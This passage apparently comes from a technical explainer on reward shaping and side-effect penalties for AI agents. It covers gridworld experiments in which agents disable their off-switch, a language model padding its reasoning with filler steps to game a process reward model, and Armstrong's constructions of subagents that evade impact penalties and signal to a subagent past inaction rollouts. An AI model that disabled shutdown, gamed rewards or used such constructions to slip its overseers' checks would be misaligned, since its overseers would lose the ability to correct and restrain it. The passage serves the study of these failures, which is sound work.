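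A term of another form may still be harmless in a particular environment. If the one-sided bonus in the ring were 1 instead of 3, a lap would earn 3 in bonuses and lose 4 in step penalties, so the robot would still go straight to the goal. But this depends on the size of the step penalty. If a better motor halved it, a lap would earn 3 and lose 2, and the robot would start to circle. Giving a bonus only once also stops it from piling up, though *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus for a milestone can still change which path the agent prefers.

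### A penalty of this form cannot forbid anything

Since the theorem holds in every environment, it still holds when the agent searches better or gains new options. However capable an agent becomes, it can't gain extra reward from a potential-based term by cycling through the same states. But the term also can't deter an optimal agent from anything it would otherwise do.

In the vase room, with γ = 0.9, the robot's four-step path through the vase is worth 0.729 and the six-step detour 0.590. Suppose the potential is 10 while the vase is whole, and 0 once the vase is broken or the robot reaches the door. This seems to discourage breaking the vase, because that step loses 10, while an ordinary step with the vase intact loses only 1.

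On the straight path, the robot loses 1 on the first step and 9 on the second after discounting, for a total of 10. On the detour, it loses 1 on each of the first five steps, which comes to 4.095 after discounting. It then loses the whole potential of 10 on reaching the door, which comes to 5.905 after discounting, so the total is also 10. The straight path is still better by 0.139, and would be even if the potential were a million.

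A penalty like this can even restrain a weak agent but fail to restrain a stronger one that searches further ahead. Suppose the robot counts only the rewards in its next T steps. If it stands still, it keeps the vase and hasn't yet lost the whole potential, so its total is −10 + 10 × 0.9ᵀ. Walking straight through the vase gives −9.271. Standing still scores higher for any T up to 24, so the robot leaves the vase intact. From 25 steps onwards, walking through the vase scores higher, so the robot breaks it without ever finding a flaw in the penalty.

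Eric Wiewiora proved a result that helps to explain this. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table of estimates of each action's value in each state and corrects them from experience. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) restate his result in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*: adding a potential-based term has the same effect on learning as adding Φ(s) to the initial estimates for state s. Given the same experiences, an agent with the added term and an agent with the changed initial estimates choose each action with the same probability. The penalty is therefore only an initial guess about which states are good, and enough experience corrects it.

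To restrain an optimal agent, a penalty must therefore change which policy is optimal. One way is to break the condition on terminal states. If the robot keeps the potential of 10 when it reaches the door with the vase whole, the detour gains 0.9⁶ × 10 ≈ 5.31 and beats the straight path. The leftover potential is then a reward for an unbroken vase, and no longer shaping in the theorem's sense. Another way is to stop gains from cancelling losses. If Φ were the robot's ability to achieve some goal, F would be the discounted change in that ability, and the changes would cancel along a path. A loss-only or symmetric penalty applies its summary function to each change before adding them, so they no longer cancel and the penalty can restrain the agent.

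### Several agents learning together

With several agents, there may be no single best policy, because how well one agent does depends on what the others do. The usual goal is a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent would gain by changing only its own policy.

Devlin and Kudenko prove that potential-based terms leave the Nash equilibria unchanged, no matter how many of the agents receive them. If the other agents' policies stay fixed, the terms along any path cancel as before, so an agent's total reward shifts by the same constant whatever policy it chooses. Shaping therefore doesn't change whether an agent can gain by switching policies.

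A potential can still change which equilibrium a group of agents reaches, because it changes what each agent tries early on, and therefore what the others experience and learn. A single agent with standard learning guarantees eventually reaches the best policy with or without the potential.

Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small game with two agents and two actions. The first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky branch, the agents earn 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they pick different ones. In equilibrium, either the first agent takes the safe branch, or it takes the risky one and both agents pick the same action. Devlin and Kudenko ran each experiment for 100,000 episodes and repeated it 100 times.

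| Added reward | Outcome |
|---|---|
| None | Matched actions on the risky branch 72% of the time |
| Potential favouring matched actions | Matched actions 100% of the time |
| Potential favouring mismatched actions | Matched actions 0% of the time; settled on the safe branch |
| Bonuses not based on a potential, favouring mismatched actions | Settled on mismatched actions |

With the bad potential, the agents missed the best outcome but never settled on mismatched actions, because mismatched actions are not an equilibrium. The bonuses in the last row did make them settle on mismatched actions, by adding a reward of 30 for entering the state where the agents lose 10. In a group, a potential-based penalty can therefore have a lasting effect by steering the agents away from a harmful equilibrium. This doesn't help if every equilibrium is harmful, and a badly chosen potential can steer the agents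 towards the harmful one.

### Shaping for language models

A language model trained to reason can also collect extra reward without making progress, as the bicycle did by riding in circles. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a small model on mathematics problems. They rewarded correct answers and added the scores of a process reward model, a second model that estimates whether each step of a solution is correct. When asked for the tenth term of a sequence, the trained model wrote a few vague steps such as "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9, and then a long run of steps containing a single word or an emoji. These filler steps scored only about 0.1 to 0.2 each, but every score was positive, so adding steps increased the reward. The total reached 146. The model also ended up less accurate than one rewarded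 only for correct answers.

One of their remedies rewards the difference between the scores of adjacent steps instead of the scores themselves. The scores in the middle cancel, as they do around the ring, so the total has an upper bound however many steps the model adds. Both this remedy and their other one, a cap on the reward for each step, stabilized training in models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

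More recent work uses potentials to give credit within long tasks. *TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) trains models that answer questions by searching for information. A teacher model estimates the probability of the correct answer, and the reward for each round of reasoning and searching is the change in the logarithm of that probability. If a search raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the model being trained earns about 1.39, and if a later search lowers it to 0.1 again, the model loses the same amount. With a 7-billion-parameter model, *TIPS* reports an average exact-match score 11.8% higher than with PPO, a standard training method. This is evidence that shaping helps a model learn, though by the theorem it cannot change which behaviour is best.

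*HarnessMDP* (Yi and Song, 2026) studies the program around a language model that decides when the model should look something up, check its work or submit an answer. It proves that adding potential-based terms to the reward preserves the best policy for this program, but that a bonus for a particular action, such as checking, can change it. For example, suppose submitting at once gives an answer of quality 0.9, while a needless check uses up time and lowers the quality to 0.8. A bonus of 0.2 for checking then makes the worse plan score higher. The experiments set the potential to zero and reward only the final result, so they don't test how well shaping works.

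Other methods use potentials without the guarantee that the best policy stays unchanged. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has a model attempt the same task several times, and estimates the potential of each situation from the outcomes of the attempts that passed through it. An action in a failed attempt can then earn credit for leading to a situation from which other attempts succeeded. In one household task, the model had to heat a mug and put it in a cabinet, and opening the cabinet earned credit even though the attempt later failed. But the method rescales the differences in potential separately in each situation, so they no longer cancel along a path, and Zheng and colleagues say explicitly that their method lacks the guarantee.

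*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which trains agents to use websites, also gives up strict invariance, on the grounds that the true potentials are rarely known in complex environments. But the theorem doesn't require true potentials. It holds for any bounded function of the state. A poor estimate can slow learning, but the best policy changes only if the added terms stop cancelling. The potential can even change during training, according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which keeps improving its estimates as the agent learns.

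## One-sided and symmetric penalties on a single agent

Of the two main side-effect penalties, relative reachability penalizes only losses of ability, while attainable utility preservation penalizes gains and losses equally. The two shapes give the same penalty when excess ability x is zero or negative, so the choice between them matters only when the agent can do more than it could have from the baseline.

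### Relative reachability

In relative reachability, every state of the environment is a goal. The agent's ability to achieve goal k from state s is the *reachability* of k,

Vₖ(s) = max over all policies π of the expected value of γᵣᴺ

where N is the number of steps that π takes to get from s to k. The discount factor γᵣ makes distant states count as less reachable. If γᵣ is 1, reachability is the highest probability with which the agent can ever get to k. The penalty is the average of max(−xₖ, 0) over all states.

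Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, say a blue one and a red one. The room has four possible states: both vases intact, only the blue one broken, only the red one broken, and both broken. An agent that has broken nothing can reach all four. Once it breaks the blue vase, it can no longer reach the state with both intact or the state with only the red one broken. With no discounting and the starting state as the baseline, losing two of the four states gives a penalty of 0.5. Breaking the red vase as well raises the penalty to 0.75.

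With γᵣ = 0.9, the loss-only penalty for breaking the blue vase is 0.475. A symmetric penalty would be about 0.523, because it also penalizes bringing the states with a broken blue vase one step closer.

Penalizing only losses fits the measure's aim of discouraging damage that the agent can't reverse. Making a state easier to reach is not damage in this sense. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that penalizing gains as well as losses can hinder desirable change more than penalizing losses alone.

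### Attainable utility preservation

In attainable utility preservation, Turner and colleagues use a set of auxiliary reward functions instead of states. These stand for tasks that nobody has asked the agent to do. For each one, Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted total of that reward that the agent could earn after taking action a in state s. The penalty for the action is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)| ÷ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

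The auxiliary set doesn't have to include what the designer wants. In the experiments, each auxiliary function gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, and five functions were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. For example, a broken machine on a factory floor makes many unrelated jobs harder.

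They concede that the symmetric shape looks odd at first, because nobody minds if the agent gets better at the right task. They justify it on the grounds that people must also be able to correct the agent. Suppose the agent predicts that people will shut it down if it does nothing. An agent that is off can earn no reward of any kind, so its abilities at the baseline are all zero. If it hides in the factory instead, it keeps its abilities, and x is positive for every auxiliary goal. With three goals, each worth 1 to a running agent, the loss-only differences add up to 0 and the symmetric ones to 3. If nobody plans to shut the agent down and it switches itself off, each x is −1 and both shapes give 3.

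The shape of a penalty can be chosen separately from the abilities it measures. Relative reachability can use absolute differences, and attainable utility can use losses alone. Attainable utility is the same as reachability if each auxiliary function gives a one-time reward of 1 for reaching a particular state.

Recent work has kept the symmetric shape. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) penalizes absolute change because this helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. It replaces the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

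### How the gridworld experiments worked

Krakovna and colleagues tested both shapes with both measures in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of square tiles. Their agents trained with tabular Q-learning for 10,000 episodes. The share of random actions fell steadily from 1 to 0 over the first 9,000 episodes and stayed at 0 for the last 1,000. They averaged the results over 20 random seeds.

For every combination of penalty and world, they tried eight values of the weight λ from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best performance over the last 100 episodes. They measured performance with a function that encoded the designer's true preferences and was hidden from the agent. The failures are therefore more informative than the successes, because a penalty that failed did so at all eight weights, while the successes relied on a tuning signal that a real designer would not have.

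The table gives the results for the inaction baseline, in which the agent does nothing throughout. It has no undiscounted results for attainable utility because the estimates had trouble converging.

| Measure | Shape | Vase world | Off-switch world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability, undiscounted | Loss-only | Keeps the vase safe | Disables the switch |
| Reachability, undiscounted | Symmetric | Puts the vase back to break | Leaves the switch alone |
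| Reachability, discounted | Loss-only | Puts the vase back to break | Disables the switch |
| Reachability, discounted | Symmetric | Puts the vase back to break | Leaves the switch alone |
| Attainable utility, discounted | Loss-only | Mixed | Disables the switch |
| Attainable utility, discounted | Symmetric | Puts the vase back to break | Leaves the switch alone |

With this baseline, none of the six penalties passes both tests.

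### The vase world

A vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward of 50 for taking the vase off the belt and should then leave it alone for the rest of the 20-step episode.

The vase is broken in the baseline, because it would have fallen if the agent had done nothing. After the rescue, the agent can reach states with an intact vase, which it could not do from the baseline, so x is positive for those states. A symmetric penalty penalizes this gain on every remaining step. The agent can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, where it breaks and the world matches the baseline again. The agent has already received its reward of 50 and can earn nothing more, so even a tiny λ gives it a reason to do this, and tuning λ can't solve the problem.

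An undiscounted loss-only penalty gives the agent no reason to put the vase back. The agent could still break the vase at any time, so it can reach everything it could reach from the baseline. No x is negative, so the penalty is already zero. With discounting, the states with a broken vase count as slightly harder to reach. If one of them is five steps away at γᵣ = 0.99, its reachability is 0.951 instead of 1. That small loss is enough to make the agent put the vase back. With discounted attainable utility and the loss-only shape, the agent avoided doing so some of the time, which Krakovna and colleagues attribute to convergence problems.

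Under the last-step baseline, every penalty performed well in this world. Doing nothing for one step would leave the rescued vase intact, so putting it back on the belt counts as a loss under both one-sided and symmetric penalties.

But sometimes a designer wants the agent to undo its own changes. Naiff and Goel give the example of a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries and should close it afterwards. Suppose an open door adds 0.2 to the robot's abilities. With the last-step baseline, a symmetric penalty penalizes the robot by 0.2 for opening the door and another 0.2 for closing it. A loss-only penalty applies no penalty for opening it and 0.2 for closing it. Either way, the robot gets a lower total penalty if it leaves the door open. Naiff and Goel suggest that an incentive to undo recent changes may be a good compromise. Undoing old changes is riskier because people may have come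 to rely on them.

### The off-switch world

In this world, the episode ends before the agent can reach its goal unless it disables its off-switch within the first two steps. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and fail at its task.

The agent is off at the inaction baseline, so it has no abilities to lose. Disabling the switch makes x positive or zero for every goal, so the loss-only penalty is zero at any λ. This penalty constrains the agent less as its search improves. An agent that searches too poorly to find the switch shuts down as intended, while one that finds the switch disables it without penalty. Under a symmetric penalty, the agent is penalized for all the abilities it keeps by staying on.

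Turner and colleagues isolated the effect of the penalty's shape more cleanly. Their agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, and used 30 random auxiliary functions and a fixed λ of 0.67. With the symmetric penalty and the last-step baseline, the agent behaved well in all five worlds. When they made the penalty loss-only and changed nothing else, the agent still behaved well in four worlds but disabled the off-switch in the fifth.

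A symmetric penalty is not enough by itself, because ability is a maximum over policies, and some of those policies disable the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary function gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is running, with γ = 0.996. If the agent disables the switch at once, it can attain a total of 250. If it does nothing for one step, it can still disable the switch on the next and attain 249. The difference is only 1, even though the agent would be shut down if it kept doing nothing. Turner and colleagues' simpler, model-free agent compared abilities only one step ahead and disabled the switch for this reason. Their planning agents avoided the problem by simulating several steps of inaction before comparing abilities.

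The baseline can also change the result. With the starting-state baseline, Krakovna and colleagues' loss-only agents did not disable the switch, probably because doing so makes every state with a working switch unreachable. Turner and colleagues' symmetric agent with the same baseline disabled the switch unless λ was above 1. The results may differ because Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight λ for each penalty. They also note that their result for the inaction baseline does not hold in another test world, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

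### The sushi world

Here a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end of the belt. The agent should let the person eat. It earns a reward of 50 for reaching a goal tile, which takes the same number of steps whether or not it removes the dish from the belt.

The shape of the penalty made little difference, as reachability and attainable utility both failed with the starting-state baseline and both came close to the best performance with either inaction baseline. When the person eats the sushi, the agent can no longer reach any state in which the dish is full. Compared with the starting state, this gives a negative x, for which the loss-only and symmetric penalties are equal. Both therefore push the agent to take the dish away. With an inaction baseline, the person eats the sushi in the comparison world too, so x is zero for the meal and neither shape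 penalizes it.

### What it costs to penalize gains

A symmetric penalty doesn't distinguish between useful and dangerous gains in ability. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for making a broken lift move, and the penalty is λ times the average change in its ability across ten goals. A proper repair raises its ability by 0.5 on six of the goals, an average of 0.3. At λ = 4 the penalty is 1.2, which is more than the reward, so the robot leaves the lift broken. A rough repair that raises the same six abilities by only 0.3 has a penalty of 0.72, so the robot would choose that instead. If the robot copied the building manager's keys and gained 0.5 on the same six goals, the penalty would be 1.2, the same as for the proper repair. A loss-only penalty would be zero for both repairs and for copying the keys.

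Greater skill can therefore make a symmetric penalty unhelpfully stricter. A robot that can do only the rough repair gets the lift moving and earns a net 0.28, while a more skilled robot that can do only proper repairs does nothing.

### Length penalties in language models

Language models trained to reason write out their working before they answer, and every token (a word or part of a word) takes time and computing power. Developers often add a length penalty during reinforcement learning to keep the working short. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) writes most such rewards as a correctness term plus a weighted length term. A developer can therefore change the shape of the length term without changing the correctness term, as with the summary function f.

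With length, unlike ability, designers usually know which direction of error is undesirable. Exceeding a target length uses extra tokens, but a symmetric penalty for missing the target also penalizes outputs that save tokens by being shorter.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on both kinds of reward. Each prompt gave a target length T. The symmetric version, L1-Exact, earned

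(1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |T − length|

With a target of 2,000 tokens, a correct answer earns 1 if it uses exactly 2,000 tokens and 0.7 if it uses 1,000 or 3,000. The other version, L1-Max, gives nothing for a wrong answer and, for a correct one, 0.5 plus a multiple of T − length, with the total kept between 0 and 1. If the multiplier is again 0.0003, correct answers of 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens earn 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2.

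*Train Long, Think Short* (Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model, with a target length that shrank from 256 to 87 tokens during training. The "triangular" reward rises steadily up to the target and falls back to zero at twice the target. The "band" reward is constant up to the target and then falls in the same way, so it penalizes only excess length.

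| Length reward | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| L1-Exact (symmetric) | 41.2% | 758 |
| L1-Max (favours shorter answers) | 46.2% | 720 |
| Triangular (symmetric) | 57.9% | 135 |
| Band (one-sided) | 55.0% | 94 |

The two comparisons give opposite results. Aggarwal and Welleck found that the symmetric reward did worse at roughly equal length. They suggest that L1-Exact may waste tokens on easy problems because it uses the same budget for every problem, while L1-Max adapts to difficulty. But L1-Max began as the finished L1-Exact model and was trained for 120 more steps, and its reward favors brevity as well as penalizing excess length. The five-point gap therefore isn't due to the shape of the penalty alone.

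Hammoud and colleagues compared one-sided and symmetric length rewards, changing nothing else, and the symmetric version was more accurate on all five of their benchmarks. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, it scored 37.4% against 30.8% for the one-sided version. It also used 44% more tokens on average, so the extra accuracy may come from longer working. The one-sided reward gives the model no reason to use the tokens it is allowed. A reward for using the whole budget may help most when the budget is barely enough, and their final target of 87 tokens was very tight for hard problems.

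Developers can also use the two rewards in turn. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training the model for about 300 steps with the L1-Exact reward, to teach it to control the length of its reasoning, and then for about 100 steps with the L1-Max reward, to shorten that reasoning where possible.

In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), the sign of the length term depends on the question. If longer reasoning gives more accurate answers to a question, the model earns up to 1 extra for length. If shorter reasoning is more accurate, it loses up to 1 for length. If length makes no difference to accuracy, it doesn't count. A correct answer never earns less than a wrong one to the same question.

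Other designs penalize only the excess over a target, which they set from the model's own answers. In the *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), the budget B for each input is a low quantile of the lengths of acceptable answers to that input, kept within fixed limits. The penalty is max(0, length − B) / B, up to a maximum. Shortening an answer that is already within budget is not rewarded, which limits the incentive to delete evidence that the answer needs. The report also favors multiplying the quality score by a length factor over adding a bonus for brevity, because a bonus can make up for a bad answer.

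*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (2026) replaces the penalty with a fixed token budget that several problems share, without penalizing tokens within it. In its experiments, explicit length penalties made training collapse. The paper attributes this to penalizing every token, including the ones needed for a correct answer, and concludes that hard limits are fundamentally better than penalties. That conclusion is too broad, since both L1 models and both of Hammoud and colleagues' models trained successfully with length terms in the reward. The explanation for the collapse also doesn't apply to a penalty that is zero up to a budget.

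A one-sided length penalty can nevertheless become stricter as the model improves. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) penalizes only length above the median of the correct answers to the same question. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) used a similar rule on a 10-billion-parameter model and found a problem with it. The training method samples a group of answers to each question and makes each answer more or less likely depending on whether its reward is above or below the group's average.

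Suppose a wrong answer earns 0, a correct answer up to the median length earns 1, and a longer correct answer earns 0.5. If 8 out of 16 answers are correct, half of them long, the average reward is 0.375. The long correct answers earn more than that, so training reinforces them. If 12 are correct, again half of them long, the average is 0.5625, and training makes the long correct answers less likely. Vollmer proves that the switch comes when more than two thirds of the answers are correct. The penalty for a long answer stays at 0.5, but training compares each answer's reward with the average, which rises as the model improves.

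After 40 steps of training with this reward, Vollmer's model scored 43.9% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a median response length of 1,122 tokens. By step 78, groups with high pass rates had crossed the threshold, the score had fallen to 34.3%, and the median length had fallen to 676 tokens. On a recent mathematics contest, the score fell from 42.4% at step 50 to 24.2% at step 78. Vollmer's remedy raises any negative adjusted reward for a correct answer to zero, so that training never discourages a correct answer for being long. Vollmer used this remedy for later models but did not repeat this run with it. The only evidence that the length penalty caused the decline is therefore the proof and the timing of the fall in a single run.

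## When the penalized agent can build another agent

Side-effect penalties measure what the agent itself can achieve, so they don't count the abilities of a subagent that the agent builds and acts through. Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures* (2020) summarizes his series of posts on when this lets the agent escape the penalty. When the baseline is inaction throughout, a loss-only penalty on the agent also limits what the agent and subagent can lose between them, but a gain-only penalty doesn't limit what they can gain. When the baseline is inaction for the last step only, a subagent can defeat every shape of penalty.

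### From the agent to the pair

Suppose the agent has built a subagent and fixed its program. If the agent follows policy π, the subagent responds with the policy σ(π). The agent's ability to achieve goal k is then

Vₖ(agent) = max over π of vₖ(s, π, σ(π))

The designer would like to know what the two could do if both of them pursued goal k:

Vₖ(pair) = max over π and ρ of vₖ(s, π, ρ)

Here ρ is any policy the subagent could follow, whatever its program. The argument then has four steps.

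1. The pair can do at least as well as the agent. Whatever policy is best for the agent, the pair could use the same one and let the subagent respond as programmed. So Vₖ(pair) ≥ Vₖ(agent).
2. The baseline is a world in which the agent has done nothing and the subagent doesn't exist, so the ability at the baseline is the same number in both comparisons. Subtracting it from both sides gives xₖ(pair) ≥ xₖ(agent).
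3. If f never rises as x rises, then f(xₖ(pair)) ≤ f(xₖ(agent)).
4. The weights are never negative, so adding up the goals gives D(pair) ≤ D(agent).

An agent that keeps its own penalty below 0.5 therefore keeps the pair's penalty below 0.5, even though the penalty is calculated without any information that the subagent exists. The proof does not depend on the goals or on how the agent's ability to achieve them is measured. It covers relative reachability, attainable utility with the loss-only shape, and any loss-only penalty with a cap.

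If the robot that breaks the only vase in the room has built a machine that can mend vases nine times in ten, the robot's loss-only penalty depends on whether the machine obeys it. If the machine ignores the robot, the robot's penalty is 1 and the pair's is 0.1, so the robot's penalty is stricter than it needs to be. If the machine obeys, both penalties are 0.1. Building an obedient mender therefore lowers the robot's penalty for the broken vase from 1 to 0.1, just as a pot of glue did earlier. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it compares the agent with the pair at one moment, not the agent before and after it builds something.

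The penalty also covers damage by the subagent. If the subagent smashes a vase beyond repair while the robot stands idle, the robot can no longer deliver that vase, so its penalty is 1.

### What remains of a penalty on gains

If f rises with x, step 3 reverses, so the pair's penalty is at least as large as the agent's. Keeping the agent's penalty at zero then does not limit the pair's penalty.

A weaker bound still holds. Vₖ(agent) is a maximum over policies that include the one the agent actually follows, so the pair's actual performance on goal k can't exceed it. A gain-only penalty calculated from that performance is therefore never larger than the agent's penalty.

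In the earlier example of a robot that can deliver one vase and an idle machine that could deliver ten, the robot's excess ability is 0. If the machine were going to deliver ten vases, the robot could get ten delivered by carrying on as it was. Its excess ability would then be at least 9, and the penalty would count it. So the penalty limits the vases the two machines deliver, but not their ability to deliver them. It also doesn't cover anything outside the measured goals, so the machine could strip the copper from the walls without affecting the penalty, as long as no measured goal depended on copper.

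One half of the symmetric penalty keeps the agent and the one it builds from losing much ability as a pair, and the other half keeps them from actually achieving much more on the measured goals than the agent could have from the baseline. But the pair can still become able to achieve far more. The table gives the penalties for the vase-carrying robot in two situations.

| Situation | Shape | Robot's penalty | Pair's penalty |
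|---|---|---|---|
| Machine stands idle | Loss-only | 0 | 0 |
| Machine stands idle | Gain-only | 0 | 10 |
| Machine stands idle | Symmetric | 0 | 10 |
| Machine has taken the robot apart | Loss-only | 1 | 0 |
| Machine has taken the robot apart | Gain-only | 0 | 9 |
| Machine has taken the robot apart | Symmetric | 1 | 9 |

Armstrong concludes that subagents undermine the spirit of attainable utility preservation, which was meant to limit the agent's power, much more than that of relative reachability, which was meant to keep states within reach. This is unfortunate for anyone worried about power, because the penalty that holds when the agent builds subagents is the one that never restrained gains in power. A commenter suggested that attainable utility preservation might escape the problem by using reachability of states as its measured goals. The reply was that the two penalties have formally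 the same problem, and differ in practice only because one is meant to keep the agent's power low and the other to keep it high.

### A corridor with teleporters

Armstrong's *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020) illustrates the problem in a gridworld. A robot stands in a long corridor and earns a reward of 1 for each turn it holds down a blue button at the far end. It can move one square per turn in any direction, including diagonally. A robot becomes very powerful in this world by stepping on one of the glowing squares placed at intervals along the wall, which lets it teleport anywhere from then on.

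To discourage it, the designer measures the robot's ability to reach a red button, which is worth a large reward Ω and which the robot can reach only by teleporting. If the nearest glowing square is k moves away, the robot needs k moves and then one turn to teleport, so its ability is Ωγᵏ⁺¹. With Ω = 1,000 and γ = 0.9, a robot two moves away has an ability of 729. Being one move closer raises this to 810, and being one move further away lowers it to 656.1.

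Under a symmetric penalty with λ = 1, the move closer incurs a penalty of 81 and the move away one of 72.9. Holding down the blue button forever is worth at most 10, so neither move is worthwhile. The glowing squares are set back from the corridor by one square and two squares alternately, which leaves the robot a zigzag path along which it is always two moves from the nearest one. It takes that path to the blue button without gaining any power. (If there were glowing squares only at the two ends, every step along the corridor would change the distance, and a strong enough penalty would keep the robot where it was.)

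Now suppose the robot can build a subagent from materials lying next to it. The robot stays two moves from a glowing square throughout, and walking to that square is still its fastest way to the red button, so its measured ability doesn't change. Once the subagent is finished, the robot stands still for good. The subagent takes two moves to the glowing square, teleports to the blue button and holds it down. If the reward requires the robot itself to be at the blue button, the subagent can carry the robot there.

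Building the subagent is worthwhile whenever walking to the button would take over three turns longer. If walking takes 40 turns and building takes 10, the subagent reaches the button on turn 13. The reward from then on is worth about 2.54, compared with 0.15 for walking.

The next table compares the robot's ability in several situations with 729, the ability it would have if it had done nothing since the start.

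| Situation | Robot's ability | Loss-only | Gain-only | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot is one move further from a glowing square | 656.1 | 72.9 | 0 | 72.9 |
| Robot has stepped on a glowing square | 900 | 0 | 171 | 171 |
| Subagent can teleport, robot stands still | 729 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Subagent has taken the robot apart and ignores it | 0 | 729 | 0 | 729 |
| Subagent has taken the robot apart but will respond to a request | 729 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

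In the last row, the subagent has committed to reaching the red button two turns after the robot asks. The request takes one turn, so the robot could still reach the red button in three turns, as before. The robot never asks, but the penalty depends only on what would happen if it did.

The loss-only penalty allows the robot to step on the glowing square itself, as the second row shows, so the subagent does not undermine the penalty.

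### Standing still under the last-step baseline

The theorem for loss-only penalties needs a baseline that the agent can't move, but the last-step baseline depends on the agent's earlier actions. Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* (2020) shows that an agent with a subagent can exploit this by doing nothing on every turn. Its actual state and its baseline state are then the same, so every x is 0 and the penalty is zero for any f with f(0) = 0. This assumes a deterministic world. In a random one, the penalty also reflects some of the environment's randomness.

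Suppose a robot builds a subagent, then stands still while the subagent smashes one of ten vases each turn. A loss-only penalty that compares each turn with what would have happened had the robot stood still on that turn totals zero over all ten vases, because the robot did stand still. If the baseline is instead inaction from the start, the subagent was never built and all ten vases are whole, so the penalty grows with each vase smashed.

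Penalties on things other than ability can fail in the same way. Armstrong had earlier proposed asking the agent to keep a huge number of facts about the world close to their baseline values ("twenty billion questions"). Naiff and Goel give the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange as examples of such facts. This measure counts changes regardless of who caused them, so it covers a subagent as fully as the agent when the baseline is inaction throughout, but the penalty still vanishes under the last-step baseline, as the others do.

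| What the penalty measures | Inaction throughout | Last step only |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world | Holds | Fails |
| Losses of the agent's ability | Holds | Fails |
| Gains in the agent's ability | Mostly fails | Fails |

### Building the subagent without a penalty

The agent can avoid every later penalty by standing still, but it has to build the subagent first. Building an ordinary helper would make the agent better at many of the measured goals, so a penalty on gains would apply. Armstrong's *In theory: does building the subagent have an "impact"?* (2020) describes a program that avoids this penalty.

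Assume for simplicity that the agent can build the subagent in a single action and that the subagent can see the agent's policy. On the next turn, the subagent checks whether the agent has switched to pursuing one of the measured goals. If so, it dismantles itself; otherwise, it works to earn the task reward.

The penalty calculation assumes that the agent will pursue a measured goal. If the agent did so, the subagent would dismantle itself and leave the world as if the agent had never built it. The agent's ability is therefore the same whether it builds the subagent or does nothing, so the penalty for building is zero. The agent then keeps standing still, and the subagent checks for one turn before it is free.

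Instead of dismantling itself, the subagent could help or hinder the agent in pursuing a measured goal. Some response between full help and full obstruction usually leaves the agent's ability exactly where it would have been. A similar construction works when the baseline is inaction throughout, but the subagent must then keep the agent's ability at the baseline after the first turn as well. Few ordinary actions allow such fine control over every measured goal, so Armstrong argues that a strong enough penalty could make building a subagent the best way to keep the penalty low.

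The argument so far concerns the finished subagent, but the agent must first get through many steps of construction without changing its own abilities much. A half-built general-purpose machine might change them by being useful for many of the measured goals, so the agent would have to design the right policy first and then build the machine around it. Armstrong argues that a superintelligent agent should generally find a way to do this, since nobody has proved it impossible. This argument is much weaker than the monotonicity proof, and Armstrong says it is the part of the case most open to criticism.

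Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, objected that the last-step baseline was never meant to be used alone, because it misses delayed effects even without a subagent. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, which simulates turns of inaction before comparing abilities, as Turner and colleagues' planning agents did. Building a subagent would then incur a penalty if the subagent achieved any of the measured goals during the simulation. Krakovna suggested including a goal that rewards reaching any state other than the one before the subagent was built. If nothing else in the world changed, this goal would be achieved only in the simulation with the subagent. The designer would need to be able to recognize that earlier state, but would not need to recognize the subagent.

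Armstrong replied that penalizing the agent for building the subagent isn't enough. That penalty must also exceed the penalty for whatever else the agent might usefully do, because the designer will have lowered λ until the agent does something. Krakovna agreed that the relative size of the penalties matters, and added that building a subagent can also spare the agent repeated penalties. On a winding road, rollouts can penalize a driver repeatedly for turning the wheel, since doing nothing at any bend means a crash. An agent that hands the driving to a subagent and then stands still faces only one such comparison with inaction.

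Armstrong later argued that an agent can also get around rollouts. A rollout simulates a particular way of doing nothing, such as a robot standing with its arms down. The robot could build a subagent that keeps the measured abilities unchanged as long as the robot's arms are down. The robot then stands still with one arm raised, which incurs a tiny penalty at most and signals to the subagent that it isn't in the simulated world. The subagent now has almost no restrictions left. This requires the subagent to have information about what the robot is doing, which is easy to arrange because the robot designed it.

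### Lowering ability by restricting oneself

Armstrong's more general diagnosis applies even without a subagent. Ability is a maximum over the available policies, so an agent can lower its measured ability by making some of those policies unavailable to itself.

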